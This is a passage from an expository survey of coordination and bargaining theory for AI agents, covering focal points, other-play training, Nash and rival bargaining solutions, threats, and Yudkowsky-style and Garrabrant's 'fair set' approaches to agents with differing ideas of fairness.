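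Lewis's account doesn't face this objection, because he never claimed that salience was enough. He thought that people tend to choose the salient option as a last resort, when they have no better reason for choosing. If Sally believes this about Joe, she has a good reason to press red. Gilbert notes the odd consequence that Sally and Joe could both press red only because each mistakenly thinks that the other is acting on instinct.

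Schelling's own defence is practical. He writes that "some rule must be used if success is to exceed coincidence", so it is rational to use the best one the players can find. He also thinks that people should do at least as well with a theory of how to play as they do without it. In Gauthier's example, if both people follow a theory that ignores the names of the railways, they can only choose at random, and they miss each other half the time. Sugden adds that Schelling's advice is good for a reader even if nobody else has read it, and gets better as more people follow it.

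Gilbert is right about agents who know only the payoffs, what stands out, and that they are both rational. But very little further evidence is enough to change what they should do. If Sally thinks Joe is 28% likely to press red and 24% likely to press each of the other colours, she should press red. The evidence has to be stronger when interests conflict. In the Scheduling Game, if Row's assistant will name slot 1 or slot 2, Column's assistant should accept slot 1 only if it is more than 75% sure that Row's assistant will name slot 1. For AI agents, the relevant evidence is about how other AI agents choose, and *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa et al., 2026) finds that language models often match each other's choices about as well as people do.

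### Agents without shared labels

A name or position can guide two players only if it means the same to both. In *Learning How to Cooperate*, Crawford and Haller (1990) study players who want the same thing and meet repeatedly, but have no common way of describing their options. Neither player can aim for "the left one", because the other player's left may be different. They can only use strategies that would work equally well if someone shuffled the names.

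Goyal and Janssen (1996), in *Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?*, explain how players' earlier choices can make one option unique even though none was at the start. With three options, both players choose at random in the first round. If they match, they repeat their choices. If they don't, they both choose the one remaining option in the second round.

With two options, this doesn't work, because after a mismatch the players have tried both options between them, and they will miss again if both stay or both switch. They have to keep choosing at random until they match, which takes two rounds on average. With three options, it takes only 1⅔ rounds. *The Optimal Way to Play the Most Difficult Repeated Coordination Games* (2021) shows that games of matching choices take the longest, on average, of all two-player games of a given size in which both players win or both lose. Boosey (2024)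 adds a cost of switching and finds that players should keep their current choice if they are confident enough that it is compatible with the other's.

Goyal and Janssen point out that the players can still fail after they have matched. They could repeat their choices or alternate between the two matching pairs. Either plan would keep them coordinated forever if both followed it, but they fail to match if one repeats while the other alternates. Even the meaning of "do the same again" depends on language. Suppose one player's word for an option means the top one until noon and the bottom one afterwards. Each player could then sincerely accuse the other of changing. So the players still need a convention for how to continue.

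Machine learning researchers face this problem when they train agents by self-play, in which an agent practises with copies of itself. The copies develop conventions that fail with other partners. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) proposed a remedy in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, where "zero-shot" means that separately trained agents have to coordinate the first time they meet.

"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination illustrates the method with a game of ten levers. Two players each get 1 if they pull the same one of nine levers, 0.9 if they both pull the tenth, and nothing if they pull different levers. Agents trained by self-play usually settle on one of the nine, but agents from separate training runs will probably settle on different ones. In other-play, the training program randomly shuffles the names of the nine equivalent levers for one of the partners in each game. An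 agent that always pulls "lever 3" then matches its partner only one time in nine. If both agents pull the tenth lever, they get 0.9 every time, so they learn to do that.

Bacharach and Stahl had already analysed this game in 1997, with bottles as the options. Variable frame theory gives the same answer, because a certain 0.9 is better than a one in nine chance of 1. Level-k reasoning can give a different answer when the odd option is worth less. If there are three bottles, and the odd one pays 0.51 while the others pay 1, variable frame theory still selects the odd one. But a level-1 player who notices every difference should choose one of the others, unless they are at least 97% sure that an instinctive partner would sort the bottles by shape.

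Hu and colleagues also tested other-play on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own. Agents trained by self-play scored about 24 out of 25 with their training partners, but less than 3 with agents from other training runs. Other-play raised the second score to about 15.

Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues showed in 2021 that other-play can still leave several equally good strategies that don't work together, the same problem Goyal and Janssen had found in Crawford and Haller's theory. Treutlein and colleagues' remedy is a tie-breaking rule shared by every training run, so developers still need to agree on the rule. Hu and colleagues' later method, off-belief learning, also prevents private codes, but does so by having an agent interpret its partner's past moves as if the partner had chosen them by some simple fixed policy, such as at random.

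Other-play also requires knowing which options are equivalent. Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics (2017) show that equivalence is harder to define than it seems. For example, two players in apparently similar positions may differ because only one of them can lose money. In *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025), Muglich, Forkel and colleagues have agents learn which relabellings leave their expected score unchanged, so developers don't have to list them.

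Agents that ignore labels lose any gain from the labels they share. If all ten levers pay 1, they match only one time in ten, while agents who both choose "lever 1" match every time if they number the levers alike. Suppose they number them alike with probability s and never match otherwise. Choosing lever 1 is then better than choosing at random if s is above 10%. If the tenth lever pays 0.9, though, agents can match on it without labels, so lever 1 is better only if s is above 90%.

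Without a shared coin, a rule that treats the players in the Scheduling Game alike gives each at most 1. If both assistants choose slot 1 because it comes first, Row gets 3 and Column gets 1, so Column loses nothing under the arbitrary rule. Players lose less by ignoring labels when they meet often. Palfrey and Rogers (2014), in *Symmetric play in repeated allocation games*, find that requiring patient players to use the same strategy barely restricts the payoffs they can achieve. If the two assistants schedule a meeting every week, each can choose at random between slots 1 and 2 until they meet, and then they can alternate between the two slots, for an average of nearly 2 each.

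## The view that agents should choose a fair division

If the two assistants in the Scheduling Game settle on slot 1 because it comes first, Column could reasonably ask why the order of a list should decide who does better. Few people would object to tossing a shared coin between slots 1 and 2, since the game looks the same from both sides. A fair agreement is harder to define when the players' positions differ.

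### The bargaining problem

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, described such situations with just two things. The feasible set contains every pair of payoffs that the players could get by agreement. The disagreement point is the pair they get if they don't agree. In the Scheduling Game, the disagreement point is (0, 0). The players can agree to choose between outcomes at random, so the feasible set is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 3). A bargaining solution is a rule that picks one agreement, given the feasible set and the disagreement point.

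The players also need some way to carry out what they agree on, such as a contract or programs that read each other's code. Such programs can sustain many agreements, so their designers could use a bargaining solution to choose one.

Payoffs here are utilities, numbers that represent only a player's preferences, including preferences between gambles. If getting nothing has utility 0 and someone is indifferent between a pen and a coin toss for a watch, the watch has twice the utility of the pen. Multiplying all of a player's utilities by ten, or adding five to each, doesn't change the preferences they represent. So a gain of 2 for Row isn't necessarily larger than a gain of 1 for Column, and a theory that compares them needs a common scale that the utilities don't provide.

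Nash set out conditions that a reasonable solution should meet. Economists now usually list four:

- **Efficiency.** The agreement is Pareto efficient.
- **Scale invariance.** Multiplying one player's utilities by a positive number doesn't change which agreement the solution picks.
- **Symmetry.** If the problem looks the same from both sides, both players get the same payoff.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** If the solution picks an agreement from a large set, it picks the same one from any smaller set that still contains it.

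Nash proved that only one rule meets all four. It picks the agreement that maximises the product of the players' gains,

(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂),

where u₁ and u₂ are the players' payoffs from the agreement and d₁ and d₂ are their payoffs from disagreement.

The proof starts by shifting and rescaling the utilities so that the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the agreement with the largest product is (1, 1). No feasible pair can then add up to more than 2, because mixing a little of such a pair with (1, 1) would give a product above 1. The feasible set therefore fits inside a symmetric set whose frontier is the line where payoffs add up to 2. By symmetry and efficiency, (1, 1) is the solution for the larger set, and by independence it is still the solution when the extra options are removed. By scale invariance, the original problem has the same solution in its original units.

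In Nash's example, Bill and Jack can barter but have no money. Under Nash's rule, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5, but this doesn't mean Bill benefits more, because each man's utility scale is arbitrary.

### Three rivals to Nash's rule

Independence is the most disputed of the four conditions. Options that heavily favour one player could strengthen that player's bargaining position, yet under Nash's rule the player can lose all of them without getting a worse deal.

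Kalai and Kalai (2011) note a related criticism that Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky made in 1975: Nash's rule lacks monotonicity. Suppose the efficient outcomes run in straight lines from (0, 1) through (0.75, 0.75) to (1, 0), and disagreement gives both players 0. Nash's rule picks (0.75, 0.75). Now suppose new options are added, so that the efficient outcomes form a straight line from (0, 1) to (1, 0.7). Whatever player 1 gets, player 2 can now get at least as much as before. But Nash's rule now picks (1, 0.7), so player 2's payoff falls from 0.75 to 0.7.

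The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution avoids this. It takes the most that each player could get from any agreement the other would accept, and picks the efficient agreement that gives each player the same fraction of their own maximum. In the example, both players go from 0.75 to about 0.77. The rule keeps efficiency, scale invariance and symmetry, but replaces independence with monotonicity.

Two other rules give up scale invariance instead. The egalitarian solution gives both players the same gain over disagreement and makes that gain as large as possible. The utilitarian solution maximises the sum of the payoffs, regardless of the disagreement point.

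To compare the four solutions, suppose two players divide a sum of money and get nothing if they disagree. Player 1 values a share x at x, and player 2 values the rest at √(1 − x). The Nash solution maximises x√(1 − x), which gives x = 2/3. Each player's best possible payoff is 1, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions both require x = √(1 − x), which gives x ≈ 0.618. The utilitarian solution maximises x + √(1 − x), which gives x = 0.75.

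| Solution | Rule | Condition it gives up | Player 1's share | Share after doubling player 2's scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | Largest product of gains | Monotonicity | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | Equal fractions of each player's best | Independence | 0.618 | 0.618 |
| Egalitarian | Equal gains | Scale invariance | 0.618 | 0.828 |
| Utilitarian | Largest sum | Scale invariance | 0.75 | 0 |

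The last column uses 2√(1 − x) for player 2. This describes the same preferences, but the egalitarian solution now gives player 1 a much larger share, and the utilitarian solution gives player 1 nothing. Neither rule can be used until someone has decided how to compare the two players' utilities. If we multiply player 2's utility by 1.155, both rules agree with Nash's and give x = 0.667. Using Nash's rule therefore in effect means choosing a scale on which the division with equal gains also has the largest total.

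Nash's rule gives player 2 only a third of the money because player 2 is cautious about risk. With a square-root utility, player 2 would be just as happy with a certain quarter of the money as with a coin toss for all of it. If player 2 were indifferent to risk, with a utility of 1 − x, the rule would divide the money equally. Many people would say that giving a cautious player less reflects bargaining power rather than justice.

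### Why self-interested agents might end up there

Nash also argued that agents who care nothing for fairness would reach his solution. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), he considered a game in which both players simultaneously name the payoff they want. They get what they asked for if the demands are compatible, and their disagreement payoffs if not. Every efficient pair of demands is an equilibrium, because a player who asked for more would make the demands incompatible, and a player who asked for less would get less.

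To choose between these equilibria, Nash made the players slightly unsure which demands are compatible. A player who demands 1% more gets 1% more if the demands are compatible, but makes that slightly less likely. In equilibrium, these two effects balance for both players. If both face the same uncertainty, a 1% increase must be equally risky for each, which happens only where the other player loses 1% when one gains 1%. The product of the payoffs is largest at that point. In the example, player 1 gets two thirds of the money there. Raising player 1's share by 1% would take 2% of player 2's money, which would lower player 2's utility by 1%.

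The game theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa accepted the mathematics but wrote of the argument, "we fail to see why it is relevant". Duman and Trockel (2020), in *Nash Smoothing on the Test Bench*, raise a more specific doubt. They let the same excess in the demands reduce one player's chance of success more than the other's. Any efficient division that gives both players something can then be the one that survives, depending on how unequal the effect is. Nash's result therefore depends on assuming that the uncertainty affects both players equally, much as his first argument depended on the symmetry axiom.

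In 1982 Ariel Rubinstein modelled the haggling itself. The players take turns making offers, and each round of delay multiplies the value of a deal by δ₁ for player 1 and δ₂ for player 2, both below 1. If neither makes threats it wouldn't carry out, the first proposer offers just enough to make the other player indifferent between accepting and waiting to make a counteroffer. The lecture notes for MIT's *Game Theory* (2005) give the result for players who value money in proportion to its amount. Player 1, who proposes first, gets

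(1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂),

and player 2 accepts at once. If both have δ = 0.9, player 1 gets 53%. If player 2 is less patient, with δ₂ = 0.8, player 1 gets 71%.

The same reasoning applies to the example with the square root. If both players have the same δ, player 1 proposes to keep (1 − δ²)/(1 − δ³) of the money. This share is 0.701 when δ is 0.9 and 0.670 when δ is 0.99, and it approaches Nash's 0.667 as δ approaches 1. Ken Binmore, Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky showed in 1986 that the division generally approaches Nash's when the players are equally patient. When one player is more patient, that player gets more than Nash's rule gives.

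H. Peyton Young's evolutionary account, also from 1993, needs much less reasoning. It applies the model of adaptation and rare mistakes to Nash's demand game. People from two populations meet in pairs, and each sees a sample of past demands. Suppose custom gives player 1's side half the money, and demands move in steps of one hundredth. People on player 2's side will give up a hundredth once about 1% of the demands they see ask for it, since they would rather lose a little than risk losing the deal. People on player 1's side hold out until the figure is 2%. Mistakes therefore tend to move the custom in player 1's favour. At two thirds, both sides give way at about 1.5%, so mistakes no longer favour either side. In the long run the custom stays near the Nash solution if both sides see equally large samples, and a side that sees more past bargains does better.

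All three arguments favour Nash's rule, but *On bargaining norms as solutions to cost–minimization problems* (Tatur, 2024) shows that a similar approach can favour other rules. Tatur assumes that people can break a norm at some cost to themselves, and looks for the division that a society can sustain most easily. That division may be the Nash solution, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution or an equal split of the money, depending on what determines the cost of breaking the norm.

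A mediator might also use Nash's rule to make agreement as likely as possible. Bastianello and LiCalzi (2019), in *The Probability to Reach an Agreement as a Foundation for Axiomatic Bargaining*, observe that hardly anyone applies the rule in practice, partly because it is unclear what a product of utilities means. They replace each player's utility with the probability that the player will accept a proposal. If the mediator thinks the two decisions are independent, the product is the probability that both players accept, which Nash's rule maximizes.

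The best rule depends on how the mediator believes the players' decisions are related. If their acceptance thresholds tend to rise and fall together, the chance that both accept is the smaller of their two acceptance probabilities, and the mediator should use the egalitarian rule. If one threshold is high exactly when the other is low, the mediator should use the utilitarian rule. If the decisions are independent and the payoffs in the example are treated as acceptance probabilities, there is a 38% chance that both players accept Nash's division. Choosing a rule this way is sound advice for someone who wants a deal, but it gives the players no reason to think the deal is fair.

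### Threats

All of these rules except the utilitarian one depend on the disagreement point, so a player can gain by changing it. Suppose two players who value money in proportion to its amount are dividing $100. With a disagreement point of (0, 0), Nash's rule gives each $50. Now suppose player 1 can credibly threaten to spend $10 to destroy $20 of player 2's property if talks fail. The disagreement point becomes (−10, −20), and player 1 gets $55. The threat gains player 1 $5, which is half the difference between the harm to player 2 and the cost to player 1.

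Nash's 1953 theory includes such threats. Each player first commits to what it will do if talks fail, knowing that the two will then bargain and reach the bargaining solution. When the players can pay each other, each should choose the threat that maximises its own payoff minus the other's. They then carry out the plan with the largest total payoff and divide the gain over the threatened outcome equally. Kalai and Kalai call the resulting payoffs the cooperative-competitive value, or coco value.

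In 1963 Harsanyi extended this to any number of players. In his solution, every coalition has a threat against everyone outside it, and its members divide their gains by Nash's rule. The same weights on the players' utilities must work for every coalition. With two players and a given disagreement point, this is the Nash solution. When two players can pay each other, it is the coco value. With more players and payments, it is a version of the Shapley value, which gives each player a share based on how much they add to the coalitions they might join.

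Several of the standard solutions are special cases of one theory, which partly answers the complaint that there are too many solutions. The theory also explains where the disagreement point comes from. But the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution isn't a special case of the theory, and Harsanyi noted that games with three or more players can have more than one solution of this kind.

The more serious worry, raised by the pseudonymous writer Diffractor in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, is that such a theory rewards agents for inventing ways to hurt each other, even if they never use them. In a two-player game, a player who can, at no cost, do something the other would pay $1,000 to avoid is owed $500 under the theory. A defender could say that the theory only describes the power agents have, and that payoffs already include any reluctance to do harm. That would make the theory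 better suited to forecasting than to guiding how agents are designed.

Diffractor traces the problem to the axiom that having more options never hurts a player. This axiom fails in Chicken, where a driver whose car has no steering wheel can expect the other to swerve. Diffractor instead suggests a fallback that both players would want to carry out. The fallback must be a correlated equilibrium, in which a shared signal tells each player what to do and neither gains by ignoring it. The players then divide any remaining gain equally.

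This excludes threats that a player makes only because it expects the other to give in. But a game can have many correlated equilibria, as Diffractor acknowledges. Suppose the drivers in Chicken can pay each other. If the fallback is that Row dares and Column swerves, Row keeps 5 and Column keeps 1, because their payoffs already add up to the maximum of 6. If the fallback is the mixed equilibrium, each ends up with 3. The fallback determines the division, so the players still have to select an equilibrium. One commenter objects that an agent that can choose its whole policy in advance may still do best by committing to the harmful fallback.

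### Hidden preferences

The theory assumes that the players know each other's utilities. If they have to report them instead, they may have reason to lie. In the square-root example, player 2 can claim to be indifferent to risk. Both Nash's rule and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule then divide the money equally, so player 2 gets a half instead of about a third. The egalitarian and utilitarian rules are even easier to exploit. Player 2 can reduce player 1's share to 0.39 under the egalitarian rule by halving its reported utility, and can take everything under the utilitarian rule by doubling it.

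*Compromise by "Multimatum"* (Echenique and Núñez, 2026) offers a rule that needs no such reports. An option's score for a player is the fraction of all possible options that are no better for that player. This puts both players on a common scale that doesn't depend on how either expresses their utility. The compromise is the option that maximizes the lower of the two players' scores. In the example, player 1's score is x and player 2's is 1 − x, so each gets half.

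An arbitrator can bring about a fair compromise without knowing what either player wants. Player 1 proposes a set of options. Player 2 either chooses one of them or replies with another set, at least as large, from which player 1 must choose. Suppose player 1 proposes every division that gives it 60% or more. That set covers 40% of the options, so player 2 can reply with every division that gives player 1 40% or less, and player 1 ends up with 40%. If player 1 instead proposes every division that gives it at least half, player 2 can't get more than half by replying. Echenique and Núñez prove that under broad conditions the players always reach the compromise if each foresees the other's best reply.

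But someone still has to decide how to count the options, and variants of a policy may have no natural measure, unlike shares of a sum of money. If the arbitrator's measure gives two thirds of the total weight to divisions in which player 1 gets less than half, the compromise gives player 1 only 37.5%. So a player who can't gain by misreporting preferences may still gain by influencing the measure.

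### Which division is fair?

Players who accept the same axioms can also disagree about how to describe the problem. In *A Perspective-Invariant Approach to Nash Bargaining*, Nalebuff (2019) recalls negotiating with a company 2,000 times the size of his own over how to split $5 million of savings. The larger company asked for 80%, arguing that money meant less to it, so it needed more to gain as much. Nalebuff's side replied that a company that cared so little about money could easily give up 80%. The larger company was comparing each side's gain over no deal, while Nalebuff's side was comparing what each would sacrifice from its best possible deal.

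Nalebuff shows that Nash's axioms can give different answers for gains and sacrifices. Abe and Bea are dividing a serving of broccoli. Bea would like all of it, while Abe has no use for more than two thirds. If each measures utility from 0 to 1, the rules recommend:

| Rule | Bea's part of the serving | Abe's part |
|---|---|---|
| Nash, applied to gains | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Nash, applied to sacrifices | 2/3 | 1/3 |
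| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 3/5 | 2/5 |
| Utilitarian | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Nalebuff proves that a solution must lie between the last two rows if it has to give the same answer from both perspectives and independence applies only to options that neither player would rule out. This excludes the second row but still allows Bea to get anything from a third to three fifths.

Small differences can prevent a deal. Suppose that in the square-root example player 1's agent follows Nash and demands 66.7% of the money, while player 2's follows Kalai and Smorodinsky and demands 38.2%. The demands exceed the total by less than 5%, but both players get nothing.

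In 1986, Van Damme proposed a way to settle such conflicts. When the players' rules clash, they remove every outcome that gives either player more than that player just demanded, then apply their rules again to what is left. Nash's rule still gives player 1 66.7%, because independence means that removing other options doesn't affect it. But the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule depends on the most each player could get, so player 2's demand falls to 35.6%, then to 34.4%, and eventually to the 33.3% that Nash's rule gives. An agent that expects this procedure has a selfish reason to adopt Nash's rule from the start. But both agents would first have to accept the procedure, and player 2's agent has an obvious reason to refuse.

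## Fair sets: dealing with agents who disagree about fairness

Two agents that each insist on their own idea of fairness can lose everything over a small difference, as when one follows Nash's rule and the other follows the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule. An agent that always gives way avoids such losses but can be exploited. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), suggested a rule between these extremes in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*.

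### Accepting an unfair deal on one condition

In Yudkowsky's example, agents A and B play four rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 2. They can read each other's code, so they can make binding deals. If both always cooperate, each gets 12, which A thinks is fair. But B will agree only to a deal in which A cooperates in all four rounds and B in three, which would give A 9 and B 14. If A refuses, both defect in every round and each gets 8.

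Yudkowsky thinks A should refuse, even though A then gets 8 instead of 9. If A's code accepts (9, 14), any agent that reads the code has no reason to offer A anything better. Refusing also leaves B with 8, when B could have had 12 by cooperating throughout.

An agent's fair point is the efficient outcome it considers fair, which is (12, 12) for A here. Under Yudkowsky's rule, an agent may accept less than it gets at its fair point only if the other side also gets less than it would at that same point.

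Now suppose B honestly thinks that (11, 13) is fair. (In this game B can get at most 12⅔ when A gets 11, but the argument doesn't depend on the exact figure.) B then sees A's demand for (12, 12) as unfair. If A gave in, B would benefit from a self-serving idea of fairness, and other agents would have a reason to adopt one too. But both can accept (10, 11), which gives each of them more than 8. A can safely accept it because B gets 11 and would have got 12 by agreeing with A. B can accept it for the same reason, since A gets 10 and would have got 11 by agreeing with B.

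The rule compares each player's payoff only with their own payoff at the fair point, so it doesn't need a common scale for the two players' utilities. But it must account for the other side's alternatives. In Yudkowsky's example, a seller offers half as many paperclips at a lower price than the seller thinks fair. This doesn't penalize a buyer who can get the same offer from another seller and end up with all the paperclips for less.

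### What disagreement should cost

Yudkowsky suggests that each agent list the deals it would accept. The list starts at the agent's fair point, say (100, 100), and continues with (98, 99), (96, 98) and so on. Each step lowers the agent's own payoff by 2 and the other side's by 1. The agent should stop well before the disagreement point if the deals become too lopsided. The other agent makes a similar list from its own fair point, and they look for a deal on both lists.

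Stuart Armstrong proposed a simpler version in the discussion that followed, in which each side gets what the other thinks it is due. If A's fair point is (12, 12) and B's is (11, 13), A gets 11 and B gets 12, which is better for both than (10, 11). In the dispute between Nash's rule and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, player 1 would get 61.8% of the money and player 2 would get 33.3%, so they would waste only about 5%.

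Armstrong's version is the special case of Yudkowsky's in which the steps don't reduce the other side's payoff. The table compares the two when A's fair point is (100, 100) and B's varies.

| B's fair point | Result in Armstrong's version | Result with Yudkowsky's steps |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 100 | 100, 100 | 100, 100 |
| 90, 110 | 90, 100 | 80, 90 |
| 80, 120 | 80, 100 | 60, 80 |

Both sides do better in Armstrong's version whenever they disagree. But B gets 100 whatever it claims, so it has no reason to moderate its claim. A commenter pointed out that B would then make an extreme claim if it slightly disliked the other side or broke ties by harming it. With Yudkowsky's steps, B's payoff falls by 10 for every extra 10 it claims.

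Yudkowsky's own objection is about partners who ask for too little. Suppose pairs of agents are dividing 100 points. Most agents think an equal split is fair, but a few think it is fair for the other side to get 60. In Armstrong's version, an agent that claims 60 gets 60 from those few and still gets 50 from everyone else. So everyone has a reason to claim 60, and when two agents that claim 60 meet, each gets 40 and they waste 20 points.

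A penalty can remove this temptation. Let s be the amount each step costs the other side for every point it costs the agent itself, so s is 1/2 in Yudkowsky's list. If both agents use the same s, an agent that claims 60 gets

50 − 10s/(1 − s)

from a partner who thinks 50 is fair. If soft partners would otherwise settle for an equal split, claiming 60 is worthwhile only if they make up a larger share of the population than s. A penalty of one tenth is therefore enough as long as fewer than one partner in ten is soft.

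The penalty also increases the waste from honest disagreements. Two agents whose ideas of fairness differ by 10 points waste 10 points in Armstrong's version, about 12 if s is 1/10, and 30 if s is 1/2. Another commenter noticed that after both agents have made their claims, each does better by reducing its own penalty, which brings the result closer to Armstrong's. So the penalty deters exaggeration only if the agent is committed to it and others know this before they make their claims. Agents that can verify each other's sincerity need only a small penalty.

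Armstrong's version has another weakness if the agents can keep negotiating. Each agent's fair point determines only what the other side gets, so an agent can threaten to change it without lowering its own payoff. Armstrong accepted this but replied that every system has the same problem. Even if a coin toss decided which player could dictate the outcome, each could promise beforehand to be a kinder or harsher dictator depending on what the other promised.

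### Refusing some of the time

An agent can't use a list of deals if it gets a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a division of $100, and if the other refuses it, neither gets anything. A responder who is known to accept anything will probably get very little, but one who always refuses less than $50 will get nothing from a proposer who sincerely believes a 60/40 split is fair.

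The responder can instead refuse some of the time. Diffractor, writing in 2018, considers a responder who thinks $50 is fair and refuses any lower offer x with probability

y(50 − x)/(100 − x),

where y is between 1 and 2. With y = 1, the responder refuses a 60/40 split with probability 10/60, or 1/6. The proposer then expects 60 × 5/6 = $50 and the responder expects 40 × 5/6 = $33.30. Other offers give:

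| Offer to the responder | Chance of refusal | Proposer expects | Responder expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 0 | $50 | $50 |
| $40 | 1/6 | $50 | $33.30 |
| $30 | 2/7 | $50 | $21.40 |
| $10 | 4/9 | $50 | $5.60 |

The proposer can't gain by offering less than $50, and doing so lowers its expected payoff if y is slightly above 1. With y = 2, the proposer's expected payoff is x, the amount it offered the responder. y can't be higher than 2, because the responder would then have to refuse an offer of nothing with a probability above 100%.

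In Armstrong's version, which allows a range of intermediate deals, the same disagreement would leave the proposer with $50 and the responder with $40. The responder does worse here because it can only punish the proposer by refusing, which means giving up its own share as well.

This policy also requires commitment. Once a $40 offer has arrived, refusing it gains the responder nothing, so a responder who reconsiders will accept. The responder must also know how much the proposer would gain. Suppose a fair trade would be worth 10 to each side, and the proposer offers one worth 15 to itself and 4 to the responder. The responder should accept with a probability just under 10/15. But if the proposer has convinced the responder that the proposer would gain only 12, the responder will accept with a probability of almost 10/12. The proposer then expects nearly 12.5, more than the 10 it would get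 from a fair trade.

The formula protects the responder but not the proposer. If a responder refuses anything less than $90, a proposer who makes the most profitable offer will give it $90. The proposer therefore needs its own limit on how much it will let the responder get. If it instead makes an equally extreme demand, neither gets anything.

### Programs that bargain by proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) presented the programs described earlier that cooperate if they can prove the other program will. Patrick LaVictoire, one of the co-authors, extended the idea to bargaining in 2015.

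A program that looks for only one deal falls back on the default equilibrium whenever its partner is looking for a different one. If it tried several efficient deals in turn, a strategic partner would hold out for the one it prefers. Choosing at random between the points the two sides consider fair would reward whichever side exaggerated more.

LaVictoire's agents follow Armstrong's version instead. Each agent accepts any outcome that gives the other side no more than the other side would get at the agent's fair point. Suppose the default is (0, 0), the efficient pure outcomes are (3, 2) and (2, 3), and each agent thinks its own favourite is fair. The first agent rejects (2, 3) and the second rejects (3, 2). The best outcome that both accept is (2, 2), which they can reach by randomising.

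To find it, the agents use a grid with lines at the payoffs from the efficient pure outcomes, here 2 and 3 for each player. The candidates are the feasible points where lines cross. The agents go through these points in a shared order, starting with those the most grid lines away from the default. In the example, (3, 2) and (2, 3) come first and (2, 2) third. An agent that finds a point acceptable looks for a proof that the other will do its part, and does its own part if it finds one. At (2, 2), both searches succeed by Löb's theorem.

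Agents must share the order because of a limit on what formal systems can prove. An agent reaches the third point only after its earlier searches have failed. To prove that one of its own searches will fail, a system would have to prove its own consistency, since an inconsistent system can prove anything. Each step therefore uses a stronger system that assumes the earlier ones are consistent. If two agents look for the same deal at different steps, they may not find the proofs they need, and both then fall back on the default.

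The order of outcomes also matters when agents are generous. If each thinks the other deserves more than the other is asking for, several efficient outcomes may be acceptable to both. They settle on whichever comes first, so each has a reason to push for an order that favours it. One suggested remedy was for each agent to accept only outcomes that are no better for either side than its own fair point. But then two agents who each insisted that the other should keep a dollar would have to burn it. Another suggestion was to go through outcomes by the product of the two agents' gains, which Nash's rule maximises. The agents would still have to agree on a list of values for this product, though that may be easier than agreeing on an order of outcomes.

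### Fair sets

In 2017 the mathematician Scott Garrabrant, working with Sam Eisenstat, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nisan Stiennon, generalized Yudkowsky's idea to any number of players, each with finitely many actions. An outcome r consists of a mixed strategy for every player. Each player has a fair set, the set of outcomes in which it doesn't regard itself as exploited. The name is a little misleading, because a player's fair set can include outcomes in which that player exploits everyone else.

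A fair set can't be just any set of outcomes. It has to come from a response rule, fᵢ(r), which gives the strategies that player i would find acceptable in response to r. Player i's fair set contains the outcomes in which its actual strategy, rᵢ, is one of these:

Fᵢ = {r : rᵢ ∈ fᵢ(r)}.

The response rule must always allow at least one strategy. If it allows two strategies, it must also allow every mixture of them. It must also have a closed graph, which is a kind of continuity. If a sequence of outcomes and allowed responses approaches a limit, the rule must allow the limiting response to the limiting outcome. These conditions mean that a player always has some way to avoid being exploited, whatever the others do.

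The players then choose an outcome that is in everyone's fair set and is Pareto efficient among such outcomes. Garrabrant proves that one always exists:

1. Combine the players' rules into a single rule, f(r) = f₁(r) × … × fₙ(r), which gives every combination of acceptable responses. It satisfies the same conditions as the separate rules.
2. By a theorem of the mathematician Shizuo Kakutani, such a rule has a fixed point, an outcome r that is among its own acceptable responses. Every player's strategy in r is acceptable to that player, so r is in every fair set.
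3. The outcomes in every fair set form a closed and bounded set, so some of them give player 1 its highest payoff within that set. Among those, take the ones that are best for player 2, and so on. Whatever is left at the end is efficient within the set, because any change that helped someone and hurt nobody would have been chosen along the way.

If each player accepts only best replies, the outcomes that belong to every fair set are exactly the Nash equilibria. Other response rules let the players reach outcomes that are not equilibria of the original game, such as mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

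Garrabrant's examples use a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. If player 1 cooperates with probability p and player 2 with probability q, player 1's expected payoff is 2q − p and player 2's is 2p − q.

**Both want equal treatment.** Suppose each player feels exploited if the other gets more. Player 1 then accepts outcomes with p ≤ q, and player 2 accepts those with q ≤ p, so the only outcomes acceptable to both have p = q. Each player gets p in these outcomes, so the efficient choice is for both to cooperate with certainty and get 1 each.

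**Both want a small advantage.** Now suppose each player thinks it should cooperate 90% of the time while the other always cooperates. It would then get 1.1 and the other player 0.8. It will accept less than 1.1, but for every point it loses, the other must fall at least 0.1 below 0.8. For player 1, this means

0.8 − (2p − q) ≥ 0.1 × (1.1 − (2q − p)),

which simplifies to p ≤ (40q + 23)/70. The same condition holds for player 2 with p and q exchanged. The best outcome that satisfies both is p = q = 23/30, which gives each player about 0.77. Without the penalty of 0.1, each would get 0.8. Their disagreement costs them nearly a quarter of what they could have had, but they still do much better than the 0 they would get from mutual defection.

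**One always cooperates.** Suppose player 1 wants equal treatment, as in the first example, but player 2 considers an outcome fair whenever player 2 cooperates. Both then accept any outcome in which player 2 always cooperates, whatever player 1 does. All these outcomes are efficient, because if player 1 cooperates less, player 1 gains but player 2 loses. The procedure doesn't determine whether they end up with (1, 1), (2, −1) or something in between.

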